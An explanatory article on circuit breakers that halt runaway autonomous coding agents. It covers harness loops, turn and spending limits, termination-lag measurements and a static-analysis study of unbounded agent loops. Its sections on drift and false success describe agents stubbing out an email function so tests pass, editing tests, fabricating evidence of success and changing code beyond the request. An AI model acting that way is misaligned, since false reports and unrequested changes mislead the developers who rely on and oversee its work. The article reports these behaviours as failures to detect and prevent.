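# Circuit breakers for autonomous AI coding agents

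## What a circuit breaker is, and how coding agents run in loops

A circuit breaker for an autonomous coding agent is a control outside the language model that halts the agent's run when a measured signal crosses a threshold. It also sets the conditions under which the run may resume. The signal could be money spent, repeated runs of the same command, a long stretch with no changed file, or a series of failed checks. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and responds to the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples.

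Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls coding agents brute-force tools because, given a clear goal and a way to test their work, they can try variations until one succeeds. When no variation will succeed, repeated attempts can become expensive. A runaway loop is a run that keeps consuming resources or changing things without getting closer to its goal. A circuit breaker is meant to stop runaway loops, and it is said to trip whenever it halts a run.

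In AI research, "circuit breaker" can also mean a training method, named by Andy Zou and colleagues (2024), that alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output.

### From house wiring to software

Michael Nygard's chapter *Circuit Breaker*, available online from O'Reilly, begins with the first houses to have electricity. People plugged in more appliances than the wiring could handle. Doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat, and some wires got hot enough to start house fires.

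Fuses and circuit breakers both cut the current before that happens. A fuse destroys itself in the process, so someone has to replace it. A breaker separates two contacts, which can close again afterwards. It has to carry its normal load indefinitely and still interrupt fault currents that, according to IEEE's *Circuit breakers*, may be orders of magnitude larger. On power grids, a relay monitors the line and sends a trip signal to a separate breaker, which interrupts the current. Coding agents can have the same split, with one program that detects when a run has stalled and another that can end it.

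Many household breakers trip immediately on a short circuit but trip on a mild overload only if it lasts, so the brief surge from a starting motor doesn't cut the power. This delay avoids false trips. For a coding agent, a false trip means halting a run that would have succeeded.

Nygard applied the idea to software in his book *Release It!* (2007). AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* credits him with popularizing it, though Brooker (2022) thinks it is unclear whether he originated it. Brooker also criticises the pattern for turning partial failures into complete ones. The pattern addresses a problem that arises when one program depends on another across a network. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* gives the example of a website that fetches data from an outside service and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer. If the service goes down at a busy time, each waiting request ties up memory and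 a connection until the site runs out of both, and even pages that don't need the service stop loading. Retrying makes things worse because it adds load to a service that is already struggling.

Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) shows the remedy in a few lines of code. The program makes its calls through a wrapper that counts failures and resets the count to zero after any success. In his example, the fifth failure opens the breaker. While the breaker is open, every call immediately returns an error without reaching the service. In a building, a person has to reset the breaker, but a software breaker can make a trial call after a while and reset itself if the call works. Breakers on some transmission lines also reclose automatically after a short pause, in case the fault was a lightning strike that has already cleared.

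The state names follow the electrical usage, in which a closed circuit is one where current flows. The breaker moves between three states:

- Closed to open: failures reach the threshold, and calls stop.
- Open to half-open: the waiting period runs out, and a trial call may go through.
- Half-open to closed: the trial succeeds, the failure count returns to zero, and normal traffic resumes.
- Half-open to open: the trial fails, and the waiting period starts again.

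Microsoft describes several refinements. The breaker can count only recent failures, so that a few errors spread over a day don't trip it. It can require several successes in a row before it closes, and lengthen the wait from seconds to minutes if the fault persists. An administrator should be able to force it open or closed.

Microsoft also distinguishes circuit breakers from retries. A program retries an operation when the next attempt will probably succeed, whereas a breaker blocks attempts that will probably fail. Programmers often combine the two, so that the retry code stops once the breaker indicates a lasting fault. The distinction matters for coding agents because much of what they do is retry.

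### The loop inside the agent

A language model on its own produces only text. To change a file or run a test, it needs tools and a surrounding program, called the harness, that carries out the tool calls, keeps the context and determines whether to call the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the harness and says the Claude models do the reasoning.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner loop of OpenAI's harness. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds without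 a tool call. Course notes from the University of Maryland describe the same basic cycle.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first calls a tool to run the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the source and test files, edits auth.ts, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth response is plain text reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that response contains no tool call.

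In this case the announcement was true, but the loop would have ended the same way if it had been false. It would also have continued as long as the model kept making tool calls. Anthropic's development kit sets no limit on turns or spending by default. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but riskier for open-ended requests like "improve this codebase".

Anthropic and OpenAI define "turn" differently. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, so the auth.ts session took four. OpenAI counts everything between the user's message and the final answer as one turn, so the same session took one, and Bolin notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. A limit of ten turns would therefore allow ten round trips under Anthropic's definition, but ten user messages under OpenAI's.

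The prompt also grows with every cycle, because each query includes the earlier tool calls and their results. A model can take in only a fixed amount of text at once, called its context window. As a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which can lose early instructions. If a single file is so large that it refills the window right after each summary, Claude Code stops summarizing after a few attempts and shows an error. This is a small circuit breaker, because it counts failures of one operation, halts at a threshold, and hands over to a person.

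### The loop around the agent

An outer loop can continue the work after an agent's session ends. *The Coming Loop*, an essay from June 2026, describes the common pattern, in which a machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. A program outside the session then checks whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program may continue the session, start a new one or send the task to another machine.

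The best-known outer loop is also the crudest. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley named it Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls Huntley presenting it at a meetup in June 2025 and publishing it that July; it went viral at the end of the year. In its purest form, as Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives it, Ralph is one line of shell script:

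```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The condition after `while` is always true. The script feeds the file PROMPT.md to a new agent session, waits for it to finish, and starts another with the same prompt. The new session has no memory of the previous conversation. Information carries over only through files: a folder of specifications, a prioritized to-do list in fix_plan.md, notes on how to build the project, and the code itself. Each session reads the specifications and the list, picks the most important item, implements it, runs the relevant tests, updates the list, and commits the change.

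Forgetting is part of the design. Huntley estimated that he had about 170,000 tokens of context (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and thought that results got worse as the space filled up. He therefore insisted on one item per session, a rule to be relaxed only while things were going well. He used the method to build a new programming language, CURSED. His later prompt for it asked for ten items at a time and allowed up to 500 parallel subagents, which are helper sessions with their own context windows. Only one of them could build and test, because hundreds of simultaneous builds would have overloaded the process. Dex thinks the value of Ralph lies in cutting work into small pieces, each with its own context window, and that people who treat it as a way to run forever miss the point.

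The line of script has no exit condition, though, and Huntley says that Ralph works with any tool that doesn't cap tool calls and usage. Mostly, Huntley himself kept his loops from running away. He watched the to-do list closely and threw it out often. Some mornings he found code that no longer compiled, and had to choose between discarding the changes and writing new prompts to rescue them. It took him a month to notice that his own specification defined one keyword in two contradictory ways, which had wasted a lot of time. More sessions were unlikely to fix that, since each started from the same faulty file. Dex adds a failure that Huntley calls "overbaking", in which a Ralph left running too long produces strange extras, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

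More recent versions give the loop a way to end. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* includes a stop condition in its definition of a loop. Anthropic's `/goal` command has a second model check the user's condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work until it meets the condition or reaches a set number of turns. For instance, a user can ask the agent to get a web page to a performance score of 90 and to stop after five tries. In a recurring routine, each task ends when it meets its goal, but the routine keeps starting new tasks until someone turns it off. *spec-loop*, a tool in an Apache software project, keeps the Ralph style but gives each work item its own branch and pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code).

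### One task in five phases

A software task usually passes through five phases: planning, implementation, review, testing and deployment. Suppose a web application lets people log in with an email address and password but has no way to reset a forgotten password, and a developer asks an agent to add one.

In planning, the agent reads the existing login code and writes down what has to change. The application needs a page for requesting a reset, an email with a link, a page for choosing the new password, and a database table that records each link and when it expires. So far the agent has produced only this plan, but a wrong assumption in it, such as that the application can already send email, will carry into everything that follows.

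During implementation, the agent turns the plan into code. It edits files, compiles, reads the errors and edits again. It also writes a migration, a script that will add the new table to the database.

In review, a person or a second agent checks the change for mistakes, such as a request page that reveals which email addresses have accounts or a link that works twice. The reviewer sends the findings back to the implementing agent, whose corrections then need another review.

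Tests check whether the code meets stated expectations. For example, an expired link must fail, a new password must work, and the old one must stop working. When a test fails, the agent revises the code or, less helpfully, changes the test.

Deployment puts the change in front of real users. The migration alters the live database, and the application starts sending email to customers.

In practice the phases overlap. An agent normally runs some tests while it is still implementing, and Anthropic says the parts of Claude Code's cycle (gathering context, acting and verifying) blend together. But the phases produce different things, and a mistake does much more harm in some than in others.

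### Protection from the caller

Nygard's breaker protects callers from a broken dependency. An agent breaker protects money, code and live systems from the caller itself.

This changes what the breaker has to measure. Suppose the agent building password reset can't get its email test to pass, and runs the test two hundred times with small edits in between. The model answers every query, and the harness runs every command correctly and returns the output, which reports a failed test. A service breaker around the connection to the model would record two hundred successes and stay closed. To catch this run, a breaker has to measure how much the calls cost, how similar they are, or whether the code is getting closer to working.

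Even a passing test may not help much. According to *The Coming Loop*, models tend to respond to a failure by adding a defence where it occurred, and a loop amplifies this tendency, so the code looks sturdier with each pass but becomes harder to understand.

Waiting also helps a halted agent less than it helps a failing service. A service breaker stays open for a while to give the service time to recover, but waiting does not fix a contradictory specification. A halted agent usually needs a change to its instructions, code or environment before another attempt is worthwhile.

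An agent can also do harm through its actions. Willison quotes the software engineer Solomon Hykes: "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop." When Willison wanted Claude Code to deploy test applications to the hosting company Fly.io, he created a separate organization there with a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only inside it. The budget is a hard limit, which holds whatever the model does. It capped the hosting bill but not the cost of the agent's model calls.

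A spending limit can't undo anything either. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can usually reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints don't cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. If the password-reset agent gets out of control during implementation, the developer loses some money and discards a branch, but during deployment it may send the same customer a hundred emails before anyone looks, and the developer can't recall them.

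## How autonomous coding runs fail to stop

The inner loop runs until the model stops calling tools, so a run can continue even when the task is hopeless or already done. A run can also end with a false report of success, and an outer loop may then continue from that report.

### Going round in circles

The simplest runaway repeats a call that can't succeed, as when the password-reset agent keeps rerunning its email test. Suppose the test needs a mail server, and the agent's machine doesn't have one:

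```
turn 31   run email test       connection refused, port 25
turn 32   read mailer.ts       nothing new
turn 33   run email test       connection refused, port 25
turn 34   raise the timeout    saved
turn 35   run email test       connection refused, port 25
```

The model picks each step based on its prompt. If a failed call only adds an error message that the prompt already contains, the prompt hardly changes, and the model is likely to pick much the same step again. Small edits between the failed calls make the run look more productive than it is. No edit to the application will start a mail server, so the agent should report the missing server and stop.

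An agent can also get stuck repeating a call that succeeds. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor and not a programmer, describes a loop that ran up a bill while he was travelling in Europe for two weeks. After a glitch erased his Codex chats, he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, and the agent began reviewing the same data over and over on a computer he could only reach remotely. An empty balance might have ended the run, but his account automatically bought another $5 of credit each time it ran low, more than 20 times on some days, and he had never set a limit on these top-ups. OpenAI billed him just under $500 and gave no refund. His only explanation for the loop was Codex's own output, which said that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally", so the real cause is uncertain.

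A run can also alternate between two states. Say an old test expects the request page to answer "no account" when someone enters an unknown email address. A new test expects the same reply for every address, so that strangers can't find out who has an account:

```
turn 52   same reply for every address    new test passes, old test fails
turn 53   restore "no account" reply      old test passes, new test fails
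turn 54   same reply for every address    new test passes, old test fails
```

Each turn changes a file and makes a failing test pass, so on its own it looks like progress. Only a comparison with the code from two turns earlier reveals the loop. The two tests contradict each other, much like the two definitions of one keyword in Huntley's specification, so the agent will keep switching between passing one and passing the other until someone decides which test is right.

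*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that failed runs spent a disproportionate share of their effort on early setup and on repeatedly inspecting the code, often after a wrong choice that later steps didn't undo. Li and colleagues collected runs by four agent frameworks and five models on bug-fixing and terminal tasks, and labelled each step with its stage of the work. In failed runs, they also traced the final error back to the decisive step, the earliest decision that had led to it. The labelling seems reasonably reliable. Two annotators independently labelled a 15% sample, and their agreement on the decisive step had a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.73. But the collection probably understates the problem, because Li and colleagues discarded 1,425 of the original 7,936 runs for timing out.

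Some runs get stuck in a loop before they reach the task. Harnesses often check the form of a model's output before acting on it, using a parser, a validator or an edit tool that replaces a passage only if the agent quotes it exactly. If a file uses tabs and the agent quotes it with spaces, the tool returns an error saying that it can't find the passage. The error doesn't mention indentation, so the agent has little information about what to fix. It regenerates the whole edit with a small change, and the tool rejects it again. The rejected versions pile up in the context. Retries that the harness makes inside a single tool call don't count toward a turn limit.

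An expensive loop of this kind occurred outside coding, in an accounting agent. In less than an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to another program or online service), ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, without any attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Citing the same report, Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, traces the loop to a corrupted empty value in a ledger. The tool the agent called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction.

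That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3 each. Someone checking the account daily would have caught Albergotti's loop early, but even someone checking hourly could have missed the accounting agent until the money was gone.

### Working on after the fix

Runs that succeed can also go on too long. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long coding agents keep working once they already have a correct solution. A logging program between the agent and the model saved the current patch (the difference between the current code and the original) after each step, while the agent waited for the model's next reply. After the run, the researchers ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct patch in an isolated container. The agent never saw these tests or their results, so the measurement couldn't affect its behaviour.

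If a patch first passes at step F and the run ends at step S, the termination lag is S − F steps. Dividing the lag by S gives the share of the run that came after the fix.

The core experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2, in the OpenHands agent framework. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent must resolve an issue in an existing codebase. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in Python, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 in nine languages. Qwen3-Coder could take up to 100 steps per task and Laguna up to 250.

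| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | First correct patch | Last step | Share of steps after the fix | Broke the fix, then repaired it | Broke the fix and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 30 | 48 | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 34 | 54 | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna, Verified | 56.0% | 38 | 95 | 60% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna, Multilingual | 48.0% | 50 | 108 | 54% | 31% | 8% |

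The step numbers and the share after the fix are medians over solved runs. The last two columns are percentages of all runs that had a correct patch at some point.

In successful runs, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct patch. The pattern seems to extend to other models and frameworks. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, although their runs were short and this amounted to only ten and six steps, respectively. Qwen3-Coder had a median of 37% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler framework than OpenHands that gives the model only a command line. A fifth model, Seed-OSS-36B, also kept working after its first correct patch on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but it solved few tasks there.

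When agents reached a correct patch, their first edit to the source code was often already correct. This happened in 82% of such runs for Qwen3-Coder on Verified and 38% for Seed-OSS on Pro, the lowest figure.

After the fix, agents spent 48–63% of their steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new ones or building the project. They spent another 15–29% reading files and searching the code. Further edits to the source made up only 2–6% of steps, except with Seed-OSS, where they reached 19%.

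Not all of this is waste, because an agent that can't see the benchmark's tests has to gather its own evidence that a patch works. Cim and colleagues accept that some verification is necessary. The 35–60% is therefore what a perfect stopping rule with access to the hidden tests would save, and a real breaker would save less. A patch can also pass the tests and still have faults that later work repairs, and the study would count that work as lag.

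Agents sometimes broke a correct patch by continuing to work. In the settings where the study reports this, 61–96% of the runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct to the end. In 3–31% the agent broke the patch and later repaired it, and in 1–8% it broke the patch and submitted a wrong answer. Both core models broke correct patches more often on Multilingual than on Verified, and Laguna did so at least once in 39% of the Multilingual runs in which it had reached one. If those runs had all stopped at their first correct patch, Laguna would have solved about 52% of the tasks instead of 48%. The agents attempted each task only once, so small differences between the settings may be noise.

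### Drift and false success

An agent can also keep working beyond the original request. Suppose an agent adding a password-reset page notices that the sign-up page has its own copy of the password rules. It merges the two copies, which breaks three sign-up tests. To fix the tests, it updates a validation library. The update changes the wording of error messages across the application, and the agent starts rewriting those. Each step follows from the last, and most succeed, but the agent is now changing code unrelated to the request. A check for repeated commands would miss this because no command repeats.

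Long sessions probably make drift more likely, because a summary of the history can drop limits the user set at the start. Huntley's "overbaking" looks like an extreme form of drift. In most of Cim and colleagues' settings, agents rarely edited source code after the fix, which suggests that they don't drift much on benchmark tasks. But each of those tasks describes one specific problem, and an instruction to improve a whole codebase leaves an agent much more room to drift.

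In a false success, the inner loop does end, and the trouble starts afterwards. Suppose the password-reset agent still has no mail server, so it replaces the function that sends email with one that just returns "sent". The email test passes, and the agent ticks the item off the to-do list. The outer loop then starts a new session, in which the agent has no memory of the substitution and relies on the ticked item. It adds a limit on how many reset emails a customer can request per hour, and in the next session it adds a reminder email. The tests for both features pass, although the application can't send anything. Every session finishes promptly and reports progress, so nothing would trip a breaker that monitors sessions individually. The longer the item stays wrongly ticked, the more code someone will have to check or discard.

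Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour on the hardest tasks in their collection. None of the five models solved any task in 65 of the 340 categories. On such tasks the agents often fabricated evidence or presented placeholder output as real results instead of recognising that they had failed. Others got stuck in a loop and then stopped early. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less.

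An agent's own tests are a weak defence because wrong patches often pass them, according to work by Mohsin and colleagues that Cim and colleagues cite. This makes termination lag hard to fix. An agent told to check less would finish sooner, but it would probably also declare more false successes.

### Why a stuck run gets more expensive

The harness sends the whole context to the model again on every turn. If the context starts at c tokens and each turn adds g, the model reads c tokens on the first turn, c + g on the second, and c + (n − 1)g on turn n. Over n turns the total input is

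nc + gn(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second roughly with the square of that number. With a starting context of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 more per turn, a run of 50 turns reads 3.45 million tokens, while a run of 200 turns reads 43.8 million, nearly thirteen times as many. Turn 200 alone reads 418,000 tokens, so the turns that a stuck run adds at the end are its most expensive. Termination lag also adds turns when the context is already large. In Cim and colleagues' core settings, the context grew by a median of 28–78% between the first correct patch and the final step.

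Prompt caching lowers this cost, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. A provider that caches prompts stores the part it has already processed and charges less when the model reads it again. If the cached part costs a tenth of the normal price, the 50-turn run costs as much as 0.45 million full-price tokens and the 200-turn run as much as 4.8 million. The bill falls by almost nine-tenths, but the longer run still costs more than ten times as much. The discount depends on the start of the prompt staying the same. If the harness rewrites the history or lets the cache expire during a long pause, the provider charges full price again on the next turn.

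Compaction (summarizing the history) slows the growth in total cost. If the harness summarizes whenever the context reaches 200,000 tokens, and each summary cuts it to 30,000, the context then moves between those two values and averages about 115,000 tokens. From that point, the total cost rises in a straight line. Over the 200-turn run, the model now reads about 21 million tokens, roughly half as many as without compaction.

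But compaction also removes an accidental limit on run length, so a stuck run can continue indefinitely. Without summaries, this run would fill a 200,000-token window after about 90 turns and have to end. If a summary leaves out a failed approach, the agent may well try it again.

An outer loop that starts every session afresh has a similar effect. Four sessions of 50 turns together read 13.8 million tokens, less than a third of what one session of 200 turns reads without compaction. A Ralph loop is therefore fairly cheap per turn, but it still doesn't stop on its own.

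Extra turns help agents solve more tasks, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues varied the cap on an agent's iterations from 5 to 300. With Claude Sonnet 4, raising the cap from 10 to 40 lifted the share of solved tasks from 13% to 38%. A cap of 100 raised it to 42%, and higher caps brought no further gain. Average token use kept rising, from 493,000 at 40 iterations to 768,000 at 100 and 886,000 at 150 or more. GPT-5 solved 47% of tasks within 40 iterations and no more after that. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger relative of the model in the termination-lag study, raising the cap from 40 to 150 more than doubled token use and increased the share of solved tasks by about three percentage points.

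Li and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that commits early to a wrong hypothesis tends to spend its extra iterations on redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits without fixing the original mistake. Their token averages include runs that had already finished, so the runs still going after 100 iterations used many more tokens than these averages.

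## Limits on turns, time, tokens and money

A hard limit is a fixed maximum on the turns, time, tokens or money a run may use. It is the simplest kind of circuit breaker, because the harness only has to keep a running total and compare it with the maximum. But products use similar names for limits that count different things, and a limit may not apply to the part of the program that repeats.

### What the limits count

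The table compares limits in Claude Code, in OpenAI's Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), and in LangGraph and LangChain, two agent frameworks from the company LangChain.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `--max-turns` | Round trips between model and tools | The run ends |
| Claude Code, `--max-budget-usd` | Estimated spending, including subagents | The run ends and background subagents stop |
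| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | Passes through the agent loop | The SDK raises an error or returns a prepared answer |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Super-steps (rounds of the graph) | LangGraph raises an error |
| LangChain, call limits | Individual model calls or tool calls | The run can end normally |

According to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, both Claude Code limits work only in print mode, in which a script passes Claude Code a prompt and collects the answer, and not in interactive sessions. When a user resumes a conversation, earlier spending doesn't count toward the dollar limit. A Ralph loop that gives each session a $5 limit therefore has no limit on its total spending.

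In the Agents SDK, `max_turns` limits the number of passes through the loop, each with one model call and any tool calls that follow. For Codex, OpenAI instead counts everything up to the final answer as one turn. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that exceeding the limit raises an error that ends the run unless the developer's code catches it. In a forum thread titled *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user complained of losing the last tool result this way, although the agent seemed to have done some of the work. Catching the error and trying one more round raised it again. Developers can now supply a handler that returns a prepared answer instead, such as OpenAI's example of a message asking the user to narrow the request.

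LangGraph's limit is harder to interpret because it counts super-steps. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions, such as one that calls the model and one that runs tools. LangChain's *Graph API* defines a super-step as a single iteration over these nodes, and nodes that run in parallel share one. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, found in the source code that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in it. The run therefore used only about 33 to 35 super-steps.

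Some of the code that developers insert around model calls also uses super-steps. Under a limit of 50, a plain agent can make 25 model calls. If the developer adds one function that runs at the start and another that runs before every model call, the agent can make only 16. A change unrelated to the limit can therefore cause false trips.

The default limit in LangChain's JavaScript documentation is 25 super-steps, or about 12 model calls, which is very low for coding. In the termination-lag study's core settings, the median successful run took 30 to 50 steps to reach its first correct patch, so this default would have halted most of those runs too early. For the Python version, LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* also gives 25 as the default. krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a lesson on LangGraph 1.2, claims that a sensible program never reaches the default, which is doubtful for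 a coding agent if the default is 25. Setting the limit explicitly and testing it where the agent will run is safer. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, the developer rkauf describes setting a limit of 100 that worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25.

Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded* describes the platform's cap on model rounds as both a safety net and a cost ceiling. But a cap on rounds controls cost only loosely, because later rounds cost more than earlier ones.

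A time limit may not stop a tool call that hangs. In the forum thread, pawel-twardziak gives code that ends a run after 30 seconds, but it checks the time only before each model call. If the agent starts a test suite that hangs, the program never reaches the next check. The harness needs a separate timeout on the tool call itself, which the Agents SDK provides.

### Why spending can pass the limit

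A harness can enforce a 50-turn limit exactly by blocking turn 51 before it starts. It can't enforce a cost limit this way, because the length of the model's response is unknown until the call returns. Until then, the running total excludes that call's cost.

With a single agent, the excess is at most the price of one call. With parallel agents it can be much larger. Suppose a user sets a limit of $10 and eight subagents are working at once, each making calls that cost $0.60. The recorded total stands at $9.99, which is still below the limit, so the harness lets all eight start another call. When the calls return, the total is

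$9.99 + 8 × $0.60 = $14.79

The run has spent almost 50% more than the limit, although the harness applied its rule correctly every time. In general, with a limit L and k calls in flight that cost c each, spending can reach about L + kc. The excess grows with the number of agents and the length of their contexts, since longer prompts make each call more expensive. To keep actual spending under $10 here, the user would have to set the limit at $5.20.

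Anthropic warns that Claude Code can exceed its spending cap and tells users to leave headroom, but doesn't say how much. Claude Code estimates the total on the user's machine, and the estimate can differ from the bill. When the estimate reaches the cap, Claude Code stops background subagents and refuses to start new ones.

A harness could prevent the excess by reserving money in advance. Before each call, it would set aside the call's maximum possible cost, calculated from the prompt's length and a cap on the response. When the call returned, it would release any unspent money. The drawback is that these reservations can leave agents idle. If a call usually costs $0.60 but could cost $2, a fresh $10 budget lets only five of the eight subagents start, and the other three must wait.

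Stopping late matters more when tools change things outside the program. LangGraph checks its limit after a super-step has committed its results. Stopping the run then can't undo an email that a tool has already sent, so the krishnaik.in lesson's claim that an abandoned run leaves nothing half applied can be true only of the graph's own data.

### Loops without an effective limit

A framework's limit does not help if the developer omits it, disables it or attaches it to the wrong loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such cases in the code of 6,549 agent projects. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions with no effective limit to stop it. In a feedback path, the result of a step leads the program to repeat that step. Costly actions include model calls, tool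 calls and runs of other agents. State-growing actions add to something the agent carries forward, such as its message history.

A loop that usually ends still meets this definition if nothing is guaranteed to stop it when the model's output, a tool's result or an error keeps it going. Hou and colleagues also worry that attackers could exploit such a loop with an ordinary request or document written to keep the agent busy.

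Their main example comes from the repository dataelement/bisheng, in code that connects an application to models from the company Moonshot. Simplified, it works like this:

```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    result = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = result.finish_reason
    for tool_call in result.tool_calls:
        if tool_call.name == "$web_search":
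            messages.append(result)
            messages.append(tool_message)
        else:
            break
return result
```

Each time the model requests a web search, the program adds two messages to the history and calls the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends only when the model responds without requesting a search.

The `break` leaves only the inner `for` loop, so the outer loop keeps running. If the model's first request is for some other tool, the program adds nothing to the history, and `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls". The outer loop then sends the model the same prompt again, which may well produce the same request.

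Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, that finds these loops by static analysis, meaning that it examines the code without running it. It handles Python projects that use any of eight frameworks, and works in six steps:

1. It reads the code and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, state changes, exits and limits in one common format. It also records connections that the framework creates, such as a tool that the developer registers in one file and the framework calls later.
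2. It builds a graph of how these parts lead to one another. For the Moonshot code, the graph runs from the loop to the model call, on to the growing message history, and back to the loop.
3. It searches the graph for cycles, or more exactly for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It keeps those that an agent can enter and that contain agent actions, costly calls or growing state, and discards familiar harmless patterns, such as a loop that reads search results page by page.
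4. It determines what controls whether the cycle continues. This could be a fixed counter, the model, a tool, an outside system or an error. In the Moonshot code, it is the model.
5. It checks whether an effective limit covers the cycle.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews excerpts of the remaining cases. It can suggest removing a case but can't add one.

The fifth step concerns bound coverage, which is whether a limit applies to the path that actually repeats. Suppose a developer has one agent write the password-reset code and another review it:

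```
while not approved:
    code = run(writer, feedback, max_turns=10)
    approved, feedback = run(reviewer, code, max_turns=10)
```

Each of the two agents stops within ten turns, but the `while` loop restarts both with fresh counts until the reviewer approves the code, which may never happen. A limit on a nested call doesn't limit the loop around it, so the outer loop needs its own limit, such as five rounds of review.

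A limit can also fail to stop a loop that runs between its checks. Hou and colleagues describe an assistant in one of NVIDIA's repositories that calls a model inside a `while True` loop. If the response is empty, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the messages and tries again, with no cap on attempts. The code has the form of a LangGraph node. If it runs as one, every retry happens inside a single super-step, and the recursion limit wouldn't stop the loop because LangGraph doesn't check it until the super-step ends.

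### What the search found

IAL-Scan reported 74 possible failures. Two of the researchers reviewed each one independently, agreed on 94.6% of them, and resolved the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

| Failure pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents with no turn limit | 14 |
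| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 |

Retries were the most common pattern. In one case, the project LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, it ignores the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts or time. The accounting agent with the $50,000 bill got stuck in a similar way.

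LangGraph and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, accounted for 45 of the 68 cases. Hou and colleagues point out that both create cycles through calls to the framework, so a developer may not see a loop in the code. The counts don't show that these two frameworks are riskier, since they depend on how many of the projects use each one.

The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the collection. The real share is probably higher, because IAL-Scan misses some cases and doesn't look for every kind of runaway loop. But the researchers confirmed the failures by reading code and didn't measure how often these loops run away in use. Some may always end after a few rounds because the model gives a usable answer.

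The six false positives were real feedback loops with limits that IAL-Scan did not detect. Two workflows, for example, kept their step limits or fallback counters outside the loop body, where a human reviewer could easily miss them too.

### Testing IAL-Scan against alternatives

Hou and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component of the system at a time to find out what each contributed. They used the 264 projects in which the static analysis had found at least one candidate. They also gave these projects to Codex, and separately to GPT-5.5 one file at a time.

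| Method | Confirmed failures found | Other alerts | Tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IAL-Scan | 68 | 6 | 4,200 |
| Without knowledge of frameworks | 61 | 215 | 22,300 |
| Without the filter for agent actions | 62 | 25 | 40,400 |
| Without the bound-coverage check | 60 | 10 | 4,300 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 62 | 41 | 16,300 |
| Without the language model's review | 68 | 272 | 0 |
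| Codex | 50 | 90 | 141,900 |
| GPT-5.5, file by file | 23 | 160 | 18,100 |

The clearest results are for false alarms, which rise from 6 to 215 without knowledge of frameworks. Without the language model's review, people would have to inspect 340 candidates to find 68 failures.

The differences in the number of failures found are less convincing. Three runs of the full system found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, because the language model's decisions varied. The four variants that lacked part of the static analysis found 60 to 62, which is within that range. Removing the bound-coverage check made little difference, perhaps because the language model also looks for limits when it reviews a case.

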